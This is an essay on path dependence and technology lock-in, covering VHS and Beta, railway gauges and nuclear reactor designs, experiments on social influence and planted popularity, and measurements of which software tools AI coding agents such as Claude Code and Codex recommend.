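The American company RCA, a leading seller of televisions, asked Matsushita in February 1977 for a machine that could record a whole football game. Matsushita put 70 engineers on the problem and raised the recording time from two hours to four within two months. By the end of March it had agreed to supply RCA with about 50,000 machines that year. General Electric, Sylvania, Magnavox and Curtis Mathes then chose VHS too, because they thought RCA's format would probably become the American standard. The expectation was partly self-fulfilling, as in Katz and Shapiro's model, although here a handful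 of companies held it instead of millions of customers.

Arthur's well-known 1990 explanation is that rental shops stocked more films in the more popular format, which attracted more buyers to it. Cusumano and colleagues confirm that this happened, but only late in the contest. In the late 1970s, three-quarters of American VCR owners bought no recorded tapes at all, and even in 1983 only 8 percent of owners called such tapes important. VHS already had two-thirds of production by 1980. Cusumano and colleagues think VHS would probably have won without film rental, but that rental ensured that Beta would not survive as a smaller second format. In the urn models, film rental would have made the influence curve steeper, which moves the loser's resting share closer to zero.

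### Did buyers simply want longer tapes?

A profile of Arthur by IIASA, the Austrian institute where he wrote his 1983 paper, describes Beta as the technologically better format and its defeat as a puzzle for conventional economics. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that there is no puzzle, because VHS tapes ran longer and buyers preferred them.

The dates partly support the view that longer recording time helped VHS win. The first Betamax recorded for one hour and the first VHS machine for two. Sony caught up in March 1977, but Matsushita was selling a four-hour machine by October of that year, and Sony did not match it until March 1979. VHS overtook Beta during those 17 months. RCA had already turned down the Betamax in 1974, after a trial of 200 of its own recorders convinced it that customers needed at least two hours.

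But Beta kept losing share after its tapes became long enough. By March 1982 it could record for eight hours, against six for VHS, yet its share of production fell from 32 percent in 1981 to 20 percent in 1984. According to Puffert, Liebowitz replied in 2002 that the larger VHS cassette had a permanent advantage because it held more tape, which could run faster and give a better picture for any given recording time. Cusumano and colleagues found no sign that VHS pictures were better in practice, and thought Beta's may have been. A permanent advantage would also explain a steady VHS majority more easily than one that grew almost every year for a decade, which is what we would expect from increasing returns.

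Buyers may well have cared about recording time, but VHS's advantage there was also partly a result of JVC's alliances. JVC's own staff opposed the four-hour machine because it worsened the picture, and JVC didn't sell one under its own brand until 1979. If Matsushita had not wanted RCA's business, both formats would probably have offered two hours in 1977.

Park (2004), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, simulated how the American market would have developed under other conditions. Sony's countermoves interrupted the trend toward VHS only temporarily, and Park found no critical mass of users beyond which adoption was bound to sustain itself. This suggests that VHS needed a continuing advantage, not just an early lead.

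Without JVC's campaign, Beta could easily have become the standard, since it was first on the market and at least as good as VHS in most respects. According to a teaching case from New York University's Stern School of Business, JVC shared its technology so openly that it earned little on its investment, even though VHS won. Sony began making VHS recorders in 1988.

### An engineer's habit becomes a standard

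The most common railway gauge began as a local custom. George Stephenson did his early work with steam locomotives on colliery tramways near Newcastle, where the rails were 4 feet 8 inches apart. He used the same width for the Stockton and Darlington Railway, which opened in 1825, and for the Liverpool and Manchester, which opened in 1830 and was the first railway designed only for steam locomotives. His only change was to add half an inch to give the wheels more room.

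Puffert (2001), in *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks*, found that Stephenson gave no particular thought to which gauge was best. His son Robert later told a parliamentary commission that his father had adopted the gauge already in use rather than proposing it. The rival team for the Liverpool and Manchester contract wanted 5 feet 6 inches. If it had won, the line that engineers elsewhere took as their model would almost certainly have had a different gauge.

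Stephenson and his protégés kept using the gauge on new lines in Britain, and he took it to Belgium. Other engineers copied it as the best current practice or laid their track to fit British locomotives. Three engineers from the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad visited England in 1829 and widened their planned gauge from 4 feet 6 inches to match Stephenson's.

*The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* (Puffert 2000) reports that the chief engineer usually chose the gauge in a new region, and usually kept the one he had used before. Of these cases, this is the closest parallel to consistent advice, because a few experts with similar habits advised one company after another while the choice was open. The companies generally followed their engineers' recommendations, whereas only 2 percent of adopters followed the advice in the example based on Arthur's walk.

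Puffert tested how much the early choices mattered by simulating a continent of 256 local railways on a grid. Each line has a randomly assigned preference for one of two gauges, but also gains from sharing a gauge with its neighbours and with the wider network. Once all the lines exist, each can convert if the gain exceeds the cost. In 79 percent of 1,600 runs, the whole grid adopted a single gauge.

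On average, two-thirds of later lines adopted the gauge that the first line happened to use. The share rose to 79 percent when the second line used the same gauge as the first, and to 76 percent when the first line was at the centre of the grid.

A single decision could matter even late in the process. In one run, Puffert shifted every line's preferences by a tiny amount, which changed one line's choice from broad to narrow gauge. That line joined two narrow-gauge networks instead of two broad-gauge ones, and eventually the whole grid became narrow.

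A steady lean toward one gauge also had a large effect. When the narrow gauge was preferred on technical grounds for 62.5 percent of lines, 78 percent of lines ended up with it. When it was preferred for 75 percent, 90 percent ended up with it, although the whole grid still standardised on the less popular gauge in 5 percent of runs.

Puffert also modelled apprentices who carry their masters' gauge to later projects. If N lines exist and n of them are narrow, the next engineer prefers narrow with probability (n + 2)/(N + 4). This is a Pólya urn that starts with two balls of each colour. Adding this effect to the benefits of a shared network made a single standard more likely.

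A new push had to come early to have much effect. In another experiment, the early lines were all built to broad gauge, and the builders of every later line strongly preferred narrow. If the change came after 64 lines, narrow gauge still spread widely, but if it came after 72, little more than a quarter of the network, broad gauge had already locked in.

Isambard Kingdom Brunel chose a 7-foot gauge for his Great Western Railway early in the development of Britain's railways. According to Network Rail's *Why the end of the gauge war didn’t standardise Britain’s railway*, he wanted a gauge made for locomotives rather than one based on the horse and cart. He expected his railway to need little traffic from other lines, but he was wrong, and the company converted to the standard gauge in stages between 1868 and 1892.

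### What it cost to undo a gauge

By the 1860s, North America had nine regions with their own prevailing gauges. Many of these regional standards were later abandoned, and some had begun by accident. The promoters of an Ohio railway reportedly liked the whistle of a New Jersey locomotive that was for sale because another customer had cancelled an order. They bought it and built their track to fit, at 4 feet 10 inches. Most of the state's later railways connected to theirs and used the same gauge.

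Most of the first lines in the South used Stephenson's gauge, but 5 feet became the regional standard. An engineer had chosen that width for a line out of Charleston, partly because it was a round number. The city's merchants then campaigned for a route from Charleston to the Mississippi, which reached Memphis in 1857, and other companies joined it. The Stephenson lines were scattered and had no comparable backing.

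As long-distance traffic grew, these differences became expensive. Puffert calculated that in 1865 a train from an average starting point could reach 18 percent of the continent's network without meeting a different gauge, and that by 1890 it could reach 90 percent. Companies achieved this increase by paying one another to convert, buying or leasing neighbouring lines, and agreeing to act together. In 1865 and 1866, for example, two American railroads helped pay for a third rail on a Canadian line between New York and Michigan, so that trains of either gauge could use it.

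In the largest conversion, workers moved the rails on more than 13,000 miles of track in the American South in two days, 31 May and 1 June 1886. Managers of the main Southern railways had agreed that February to change together, so that none would lose its connections to the others. The conversion cost an estimated $150 a mile, including the trains, or about $2 million in total. It was cheap because American crews could pull up the spikes, shift one rail and spike it down again. Brunel's railway had its rails on long timbers buried in the ground, which made conversion much harder. In Puffert's simulation, every run ends in a single standard if conversion costs nothing.

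Delay was expensive in Australia. New South Wales first chose a gauge of 5 feet 3 inches and persuaded Victoria and South Australia to do the same. It then appointed a new chief engineer and, on his advice, changed its plans to Stephenson's gauge after Victoria had ordered equipment.

| Year | Estimated cost of giving the Australian colonies one gauge |
|---|---|
| 1853 | £15,000–£20,000 |
| 1897 | £2.4 million |
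| 1913 | £12.1 million |

The governments argued over how to divide the bill, and trains could not run between all the mainland state capitals on one gauge until late in the twentieth century. Spain has kept its broad gauge on most lines because converting them would cost an estimated $5 billion.

These conversions show that people can undo a lock-in when they have reason to join a larger network. They are weaker evidence that a better option can displace an established one. Puffert found that wherever a country or continent settled on a common gauge, it was one of the earliest. Many engineers today would prefer track somewhat wider than Stephenson's but don't think the gain would justify the cost of conversion.

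### The navy's reactor

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, where ordinary water cools the core and slows the neutrons so that the chain reaction continues. Other designs use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or graphite cooled by gas. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) attributes light water's dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early and developed it for submarines. When a civilian market appeared, light water had a large head start.

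As Puffert summarises the argument, the US government rushed the light-water reactor into civilian use because, during the Cold War, it cared more about demonstrating peaceful uses of nuclear technology than about finding the most efficient reactor. Engineers then gained experience with light water, which made it the sensible choice for the next plant.

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor programme, also had his team adapt a reactor for the aircraft carrier *Enterprise* to civilian use. According to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*, the resulting plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, was working less than four years after construction began. Milton Shaw, who led that project, became head of the government's civilian reactor development in 1964.

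Public money also helped. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) reports that the Atomic Energy Commission received about 20 percent of federal research spending just after the war and about 10 percent by the early 1960s. Around 40 percent of the commission's research budget went to power reactors. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also protected companies from much of the cost of a nuclear accident. The department estimates, with great uncertainty, that by 2005 this protection had been worth at least as much as all the commission's research on civilian reactors from 1954 to 1972.

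The liability protection was available for any type of reactor, but it encouraged electricity companies to build early, when light water was the design most ready for sale. When experience improves a technology, support that is open to every option can still strengthen whichever one is ahead.

The United States then subsidised exports by offering European countries loans and enriched uranium, from 1958, for reactors of American design. France, which had developed its own gas-cooled reactors, switched to light-water reactors in 1969.

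It is much less clear that a better design lost. Cowan writes that light water is reputed to be inferior, and sees scientific and engineering reasons to think other designs could have surpassed it with as much development. But they never received as much, so the claim rests on comparing working power stations with what engineers believed was possible. Arthur urged caution about the steam car for the same reason.

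Governments built some rival designs, with mixed results. Canada still relies on heavy-water reactors, which don't need enriched uranium. In Britain, construction of an advanced gas-cooled reactor at Dungeness began in 1965, but the plant did not supply electricity until 1983. The delay could mean the design was poor, or that its builders lacked the experience light-water builders already had.

If the navy had chosen differently, light water would probably have been less dominant. Britain, France and Canada all began with other designs, partly because those could run on natural uranium. Several types might have kept sharing the market, especially since electricity users don't care what kind of reactor supplies them. The benefits of wider use came mainly from accumulated experience, which countries could partly build up on their own.

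### Accident and deliberate push compared

| | Source of the push | One event or repeated? | Difference in merit | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VHS | JVC and Matsushita's agreements with other companies | Repeated, and stronger than Sony's efforts | Small, though VHS recorded for longer in 1977–79 | Beta might well have won |
| Stephenson's gauge | One engineer's habit, which his associates spread | Began almost by chance, then repeated | Small | Probably a wider gauge |
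| Light-water reactors | The navy, then federal funding and exports | Repeated | Disputed | Probably more variety |

In all three cases, somebody repeatedly pushed the eventual winner while the choice was still open. The clearest accidents had narrower effects. The Ohio locomotive determined the gauge of one region, and by 1880 only two short lines there still used that gauge. The change of engineer in New South Wales did far more lasting damage, but only within Australia, where it determined where the different gauges would meet. Stephenson's early employment near Newcastle is the best example of a small event with worldwide consequences, but even its influence depended on the many railways that he and his followers built afterwards.

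Accidents may matter more often than these cases suggest. Companies and governments keep records of their strategies, but chance events may go unrecorded. Economists also chose these famous cases because one option won so completely, so the cases can't show how often accidents decide such contests.

Looking only at winners also makes deliberate pushes seem more powerful than they are. Sony promoted Beta for over a decade with the ministry's early support, and Brunel was as committed to his gauge as Stephenson's followers were to theirs. In the 1870s, American promoters of very narrow railways published pamphlets, held a national convention and built thousands of miles of track, but construction collapsed after 1883. Abraham Lincoln chose 5 feet for the first transcontinental railroad, but Congress changed it to Stephenson's gauge after railway companies lobbied. These pushes failed when they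 met stronger ones or came after a rival's network had grown too large.

The people behind a successful push did not always intend to set a standard. JVC did, but Stephenson was only using a familiar track width, and Rickover's first concern was to power submarines.

The historical pushes left people less choice than an assistant's advice does. A customer who wanted an RCA recorder had to take VHS, and a railway's passengers had no say over its gauge, but someone who asks an assistant which product to buy can ignore the answer. Advice could still have a similar effect if enough people followed it, or if it reached the few people who choose for many others, such as a company's engineers or a retail chain's buyers.

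## Experiments that rerun history or plant an early lead

Historians have only one typewriter market to study, but experimenters can run the same market several times with separate groups of people and see whether the same option wins each time. They can also give a randomly chosen option a head start, so that greater merit can't explain its later success. Researchers have run such experiments with songs, paintings, political opinions, crowdfunding projects and software.

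### Eight versions of one music market

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website called Music Lab, where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Most of the 14,341 participants came from a website for teenagers. The software assigned each visitor at random to one of nine groups. One, the independent group, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other eight, called worlds, also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song began with zero downloads in every world, so the worlds could differ only through chance and people's reactions to it.

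The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, visitors to the worlds saw a single list with the most popular song at the top. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, report that a visitor had about a 20 percent chance of trying the most popular song in the grid and almost 50 percent in the list. For a song of middling popularity, the chance was about 7 percent in the grid and 5 percent in the list.

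Seeing the download counts made success more unequal. Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal shares of the downloads and 1 if one song has them all. In the second run, it was 0.19 for the independent group and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the eight worlds. In the first run, the worlds ranged from 0.28 to 0.42. The counts also made success harder to predict, because a song's market share varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The independent group's favorite songs rarely did badly in the worlds, and its least favorite rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

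The sorted list works like an adviser who always recommends the current leader. It was associated with greater inequality and about 50 percent more variation between worlds, although the difference in variation was just short of statistical significance. The comparison is also imperfect because the participants differed. Women and girls made up 36 percent of participants in the first run and 74 percent in the second.

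In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data. They found that the popularity counts influenced which songs people chose to listen to, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it, a choice they based on their own judgment.

A third run supports this. Salganik and Watts recruited 2,930 mostly older people, who each listened to about seven songs in the worlds, twice as many as before. Success was as unequal as in the second run but seemed to vary less between worlds, perhaps because people tried enough songs to find the ones they liked. The new participants also had different tastes. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of the second run but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds of the third. A song may therefore do well in one market and badly in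 another because the people choosing are different, not because of early luck.

### Turning the chart upside down

Salganik and Watts planted false leads in the same market in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). In two worlds, they let download counts build up and then reversed the ranking. The most popular song traded download counts and list positions with the least popular, the second most popular with the 47th, and so on. The false counts weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and visitors downloaded fewer songs overall.

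In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt (2019) reanalysed the downloads to see where the market was heading. In 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, the swap favoured the song that the independent group liked less, and in all 20 the better song then gained ground. The most extreme swap put the best song at the bottom and the worst at the top. Among the later half of visitors, the best song led by 99 downloads to 58 in one world and by only 75 to 74 in the other. The experiment ended while the correction was still under way.

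Music Lab's original worlds, where nobody tampered with the counts, also moved towards the independent group's ranking. Van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and correlated each half's song ranking with the independent group's. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. The table shows averages across the eight worlds.

| | Earlier half | Later half | Later half if everyone chose independently |
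|---|---|---|---|
| First run (grid) | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Second run (list) | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The ranking improved in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the first run, hardly any distortion remained by the end. In the second, a gap remained, and in one world the ranking got slightly worse.

Salganik and Watts concluded from the same experiments that the results would not have been very different if the experiments had run longer. The two conclusions are compatible, because Salganik and Watts measured how far each song's market share varied between worlds, while van de Rijt looked at how the songs ranked, which matters more for a standard. Social influence can make a good song far more popular in one world than in another without letting a bad song overtake it for long.

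### Why a planted lead fades

Van de Rijt explains the recovery with an example. Suppose that only 15 percent of people would choose A over B if they didn't know what others had chosen, but that by accident 95 percent of the first group choose A. If the next group gives equal weight to its own preferences and to the first group's choices, 55 percent will choose A, halfway between 15 and 95. If the two groups are the same size, A's overall share is now 75 percent. Only 45 percent of the third group then choose A, the overall share falls again, and B eventually takes the lead.

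In the urn models' terms, the influence curve, which gives the probability that the next person chooses A at each level of popularity, has a slope of one half here. It crosses the diagonal, where that probability equals A's current share, only at 15 percent, so A's share eventually settles where it would have been without social influence. The recovery slows as the market grows. If the first group has 120 people, A loses its majority after about 500 more have chosen, but it still has 20 percent of the market after 30,000. A company could make a lot of money from such a lead before it disappeared.

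Van de Rijt found the same pattern in earlier experiments, where the probability that the next person would choose the worse option was consistently lower than that option's current share.

| Experiment | Share of earlier choices for the worse option | Next people who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Solomon Asch's test of judging the length of lines | 100% | 37% |
| The same test when one person gave the right answer | 87.5% | 9% |
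| Guessing which of two urns a ball came from (Goeree and others, 2007) | 90% | 77% |
| The same guessing game with a smaller majority | 64% | 57% |

The guessing game is the hardest test in the table. The experimenters paid participants for correct guesses, and a perfectly rational player who saw several identical guesses in a row would ignore the colour of their own ball and make the same guess. Everybody might then keep choosing the wrong urn forever. In practice, enough people trusted their own ball to break the pattern.

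Because none of these experiments lasted long enough for the shares to settle, van de Rijt ran a longer one on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for money. Participants made seven choices between two options, such as two wallpapers, two modern artworks, two film stars running for president and two environmental measures. Among participants who saw nothing about other people's choices, 31 to 41 percent chose the weaker option in each pair. Another 3,457 people saw counts of earlier choices, which van de Rijt had started at 100 to 138 for the weaker option and 7 to 9 for the stronger one.

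The first 100 people chose the weaker option about half the time. Later participants, who saw a smaller lead, chose that option less often, and the stronger option eventually won all seven contests. Over the whole experiment, between 34 and 43 percent of participants chose the weaker option, almost the same as without the counts. The difference was statistically significant only for the environmental measures, where it was less than 5 percentage points.

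Van de Rijt concludes that a powerful organisation could not create lasting agreement just by broadcasting an early position and letting people copy one another. However, his result applies only to pairs where one option was clearly more popular. He chose options that were hard to decide between, but he also needed to know which was less popular, and the gaps in popularity ended up between 19 and 38 percentage points. Two new file formats that do the same job might be much closer in popularity.

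He also tested what happens when people can't see every option. In this version, each new choice depended on two randomly selected earlier ones. If both were for A, the software recorded another A without asking anybody. If they differed, a participant saw both options, along with the misleading counts, and chose freely. Suppose that participants who see both options choose A half the time. If A's share is x, then:

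probability that the next choice is A = x² + 2x(1 − x) × ½ = x

This is the Pólya urn, where a share has no tendency to return to its starting point. If participants choose A more than half the time, its share grows toward 100 percent. That happened for two of the seven pairs. For the presidential candidates, 54 percent of participants chose the option that 40 percent had preferred without the counts, and for the environmental measures, 55 percent chose the option that 31 percent had preferred. In the other five pairs, the planted lead was slowly shrinking.

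Limited exposure can therefore preserve a lead that people would correct if they could see both options. A shop with little shelf space limits exposure this way, and so does an assistant that answers a question by naming one product.

### Cases where the weaker option held its lead

Other experiments have produced lasting majorities for the weaker option. In one, published in 2019 by Michael Macy and colleagues, American Democrats and Republicans said whether they agreed with 20 statements on social issues. The experiment had eight worlds of about 220 people, plus two control groups with no information about other people's answers. In each world, participants learned which party's supporters had so far agreed more often with the statement, but not by how much. For 19 of the 20 statements, at least one world ended with more support from the party that was less likely to agree in the control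 groups. This suggests that the parties might have taken opposite sides if history had gone differently.

In a 2021 study, Vincenz Frey and van de Rijt asked 30 questions with right and wrong answers, including visual puzzles, art history and geometry, and paid people for correct answers. They ran each question in 10 or 15 worlds of 100 people, as well as in smaller ones. Some questions often produced a lasting majority for the wrong answer, while others never did.

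Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalysed the data from these two experiments and van de Rijt's seven choices to find out why the results differed. They compared the marginal majority effect M, the jump in an option's chance of being picked when it moves just ahead, with d, the difference in inherent appeal between the options. They counted a lock-in if the less appealing option had a majority at the end of at least one world.

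| | Questions | Questions with a lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| M greater than d | 28 | 27 (96%) |
| M no greater than d | 29 | 5 (17%) |

Macy's participants learned only which party was ahead, so a lead of one point had the same effect as a lead of fifty. The jumps were large, from 0.13 to 0.70, and usually exceeded the difference between the parties. In van de Rijt's experiment, five of the seven pairs had jumps between 0.07 and 0.23, but those pairs differed a lot in appeal. Gelastopoulos and colleagues think lock-in would probably have occurred there if the options had been closer in appeal. Among Frey and van de Rijt's questions, the jump was largest for geometry and smallest for the visual puzzles, where people needed no special knowledge. People tend to copy more when they are unsure of their own judgment.

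M and d therefore explain the disagreement between the experiments well, but some of the 27 lock-ins may have been temporary or due to chance. If 45 percent of people prefer A and everyone ignores what others choose, A will still end up with a majority in a world of 100 people about 13 percent of the time, and in at least one of ten such worlds about 76 percent of the time. Chance majorities like these are most likely when d is small, which is also when M is most likely to exceed d. Gelastopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of the majorities might have disappeared in longer experiments. They also got similar results when they used separate parts of the data to make the predictions and to test them.

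Majorities in these experiments were often narrow, and a narrow majority for a painting or a political opinion, even if it persists, falls short of a standard.

### Head starts in real markets

In 2014, van de Rijt, Soong Moon Kang, Michael Restivo and Akshay Patil published field experiments on four websites: Kickstarter, which raises money for creative projects, the product review site Epinions, Wikipedia and the petition site Change.org (Healy 2014, *Success Breeds Success up to a Point*). On each site, the researchers gave some form of success to randomly selected recipients and compared their later results with those of others who had received nothing.

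Researchers donated to Kickstarter projects that had not yet attracted any money. According to University College London's press release, *Unique online experiments find success really does breed success*, 70 percent of these projects later received donations from other people, compared with 39 percent of projects the researchers had not funded. Doubling the researchers' donation did not double the later success.

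A separate part of the study tested larger gifts. According to van de Rijt's 2019 account, projects that began with four donations later received 8.16 times as many donations as projects that began with none, but only 1.91 times as many as projects that began with one, and the latter difference was not statistically significant. About the same number of projects reached their funding target whatever the gift. On Epinions, reviews with four planted positive ratings later received 1.19 times as many positive ratings as reviews with none, and slightly fewer than those with one.

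The first donation may matter so much because a project with no backers looks as if something is wrong with it, while a fifth backer adds little to the evidence of the first four. So a small push can get an option considered without making it the winner. The projects in these experiments also didn't compete directly, since someone who supports one Kickstarter project can also support another. National Geographic also pointed out that the researchers chose recipients at random, whereas early success elsewhere may partly reflect merit.

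In an earlier Wikipedia experiment, Restivo and van de Rijt (*Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, 2012) gave an award called a barnstar to some of the site's most productive 1 percent of editors. The award had a lasting effect on recipients' effort. Their productivity rose by 60 percent, and they were six times more likely to get further barnstars from other editors. The award may have changed the quality of what people were judging, because the editors did more work. This is a source of increasing returns, but it differs from copying.

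Petitions offered a clearer test of copying. In the 2014 experiment, the team added 12 signatures to each of 100 petitions and left another 100 alone. After two weeks, the first group had gained an average of 2.32 signatures from other people and the second 1.74, a difference that could have been due to chance. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) repeated the test in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* with 400 petitions they wrote themselves, one for each combination of 50 states, four proposed taxes and a moral or economic argument. Sixty volunteers who supported all of the petitions provided the early signatures.

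| Planted signatures | Average later signatures from people who signed only one petition |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 |
| 23 | 0.51 |
| 41 | 0.62 |
| 59 | 0.81 |

The increase is statistically significant but tiny. On average, about 150 planted signatures produced one additional signature. If each supporter attracts only 0.006 others, a petition can never build momentum this way. The analysis excluded people who signed several petitions, including one who signed 321 of the 400, because they were probably not judging each one separately. With them included, the effect was not significant.

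The test also excluded other ways in which an early lead can grow. Change.org shows its most popular petitions on its homepage, but the planted signatures were too few to get a petition there, and the volunteers did not pass the petitions on to friends. Van de Rijt and colleagues think that these effects, combined with the pull of the signature count itself, could be much stronger. In Music Lab, a song's position in the list raised the chance that people would try the leading song from 20 percent to almost 50 percent.

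### Planted popularity in software

Software is closer to technical standards, because programmers build on one another's code and many ask which package others use. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, tested whether false popularity spreads in this market. In spring 2023, they identified 622 new Python packages with public pages on GitHub, the site where most programmers share code. GitHub users can give a page a star, and the number of stars is the most visible sign of a page's popularity.

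Shen and Sood picked 100 packages at random and asked people they knew to star them. They also bought 50 stars for each of 25 of these packages. By the end of the campaign, those 25 typically had 69 more stars than packages outside the experiment, and the other 75 typically had 19 more. Yet over the following months, the median package with extra stars got no more downloads than the median package without. The extra stars didn't lead to more code contributions or reports of problems either.

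In a second experiment, they inflated download counts. From 23,916 established or little-used packages with at least five downloads, they chose 4,814 at random and used a script to download each one 100 times in early June 2023. If programmers followed the counts, these packages should have grown faster than the rest, but the median package in the group gained 0.2 fewer downloads a day.

The results don't rule out an effect on a minority of packages. The first experiment had only 25 packages with bought stars. In the second, downloads varied so widely that the experiment could reliably detect a change in average downloads only if it exceeded about 83 percent. Shen and Sood add that a campaign by commercial sellers of fake stars would be longer and larger, and that they could not ethically copy one.

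Shen and Sood suggest that programmers may ignore stars because a bad choice can break their software and they can judge a package by reading its documentation and seeing how often its maintainers update it. Stars are also easy to buy. Shen and Sood warn that AI tools that select and install packages with little human supervision may not provide the same scrutiny. Their experiments planted an early lead in a market where people chose the packages, so they provide little evidence about a market where one assistant recommends the same package every day.

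### Payoffs for choosing what others choose

Standards lock in mainly because the value of a choice depends on how many others make it, and almost all of these experiments leave this out. A song is no better because other people have downloaded it, and participants in van de Rijt's study earned one dollar whichever wallpaper they chose. They could take popularity as a sign of quality or want to conform, but it did not change what they got from their choice. Van de Rijt restricts his argument to such cases and expects that lock-in may still occur where popularity does affect the value of a choice.

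This difference could reverse his result. In the example based on Arthur's walk, where a lead of 20 is decisive, a planted lead of 100 would settle the market at once, even if most people would have preferred the other option had both been equally popular. So the fact that a planted lead faded among wallpapers doesn't show that one would fade among messaging apps.

Some experiments have rewarded people for matching others' choices. Gelastopoulos and colleagues cite one by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, published in 2009, in which people chose between platforms that were more valuable when others joined them. When a superior platform became available, participants readily moved to it, even though network effects favoured the old one. This is evidence that not every market with network effects gets stuck, and it supports economists such as Liebowitz and Margolis, who expect people to find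 a way to coordinate.

The experiment is weaker evidence about large markets. Laboratory groups are small, so a few people who try the better platform can bring the rest with them, and participants usually lose little by trying another platform for a round. Millions of phone users can't see one another's choices so easily, and to switch systems they would have to replace their devices and contacts. The platforms in the experiment also differed in quality. If they had been equally good, participants would have had no reason to leave whichever one came first.

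### What consistent advice would change

Every head start in these experiments was a planted lead, including the one-time swap in Music Lab. None of the experiments tested consistent advice, so we can't tell from the fact that planted leads fade whether the effect of such advice would fade too.

Van de Rijt's arithmetic suggests that it wouldn't. Suppose that 40 percent of people would choose A without social information, about the same as in his experiment, and that people give equal weight to their own preferences and to popularity. A planted lead has no long-run effect, because A's share eventually returns to 40 percent. Now suppose instead that 10 percent of people always follow advice to choose A. If nobody copied anyone else, A would end up with 46 percent. With copying, it settles where

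x = 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.5x)

which gives about 51 percent. The weaker option keeps a majority for as long as the advice continues, even though this market would correct any one-off lead.

The outcome depends on how much people copy. If they gave popularity a weight of only 30 percent, closer to what the first 100 participants in van de Rijt's experiment did, A would settle at about 48 percent. The outcome also depends on the advice continuing, because A's share would drift back towards 40 percent once the adviser stopped. The advice therefore has a persistent influence but doesn't lock A in. If people benefited from matching each other's choices, the majority might outlast the advice.

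To test this directly, researchers could create separate worlds in which participants choose between two equally good options, see how many others have chosen each, and earn more if others choose the same one. In each world, an assistant would recommend one randomly selected option to a fixed share of participants throughout the experiment. If the advice had no effect, the recommended option would win in about half the worlds.

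The number of participants needed depends on how many follow the advice. If the contest works like the example based on Arthur's walk and 10 percent follow the advice, the recommended option should win 98 percent of the time. Six worlds with about 1,200 people in total would then probably be enough to detect the effect. If only 2 percent follow the advice, the chance of winning falls to 69 percent, and detecting the effect reliably would take about 50 worlds and 20,000 people, more participants than Music Lab had in its first two runs combined.

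## What AI assistants recommend, and how consistently

The experiment proposed above assumes an assistant that recommends the same option every time. Real assistants may vary their answers, which would weaken their influence. If an assistant recommends A to 60 percent of the people who ask and B to the other 40 percent, most of its recommendations cancel out, and it pushes the market towards A only a fifth as hard as if it always recommended A.

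The best measurements concern software tools, because coding agents (AI systems that carry out whole programming tasks) act on their own recommendations. An agent asked to add payments to a website may pick a payment company, install its software and write the code that connects to it. Researchers can repeat such a request many times and record what the agent picks.

### What Claude Code chooses

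In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested which tools Anthropic's coding agent chooses when a request names none. They set up four small new projects and wrote requests, such as a question about which database to use, for 20 categories of tool, with five phrasings per category. They ran every request three times on each of three Claude models, restoring the project to its original state between runs. Of the 2,430 responses, 2,073 contained a clear main choice.

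| Category | Most frequent choice | Share of clear choices |
|---|---|---|
| Automated testing and release | GitHub Actions | 94% |
| Payments | Stripe | 91% |
| Ready-made interface components | shadcn/ui | 90% |
| Keeping track of a web page's data | Zustand | 65% |
| Databases | PostgreSQL | 58% |
| Background jobs | BullMQ | 25% |
| Live updates | Code written from scratch | 21% |

When Ong and Vikati compared projects in the same programming language, the three models had the same favourite in 18 of the 20 categories. They note that the models share the same basic training data, which makes this agreement less impressive. When they gave a model the same request three times, it gave the same answer each time in 73 percent of cases. Rewording a request left the favourite unchanged about 76 percent of the time. Answers varied most in categories without a dominant tool.

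The advice also depended on the project. To put a website online, Claude Code chose Vercel for every JavaScript project and usually chose Railway for the Python one. A preference like this could settle which tool programmers in one community use without affecting another community.

In 252 responses, or 12 percent of the clear choices, the agent wrote its own code instead of recommending a product. It did so for every login system in the Python project and for 69 percent of requests for feature flags, which are switches that turn a feature on for some users and not others. This advice is consistent, but it leaves each project with its own private version, so it doesn't help a shared standard emerge.

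The study has several limits. Claude extracted the main choice from each response, though Ong and Vikati checked 50 of the "own code" cases by hand and found about 80 percent of them genuine. The projects were nearly empty, whereas most programmers have existing code and preferences. The figures also can't show whether the agent chose Stripe because it is good or because it appears often in the training data. Amplifying (2026), which published the study, sells software companies measurements of how often agents choose their products, so it benefits if those companies believe these choices matter.

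### Agents from different companies

A month later, Ong (2026) repeated the exercise with two agents in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*. Ong gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the same requests in 12 categories and five projects, and collected 1,470 responses. The agents' top choice was the same in seven categories, but in six of those it was code written from scratch. The only product that was the top choice for both was Grafana, for collecting logs.

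| Tool | Chosen by Codex | Chosen by Claude Code | Owned by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statsig (feature flags) | 27% | 0% | OpenAI |
| Bun (runs JavaScript programs) | 13% | 63% | Anthropic |
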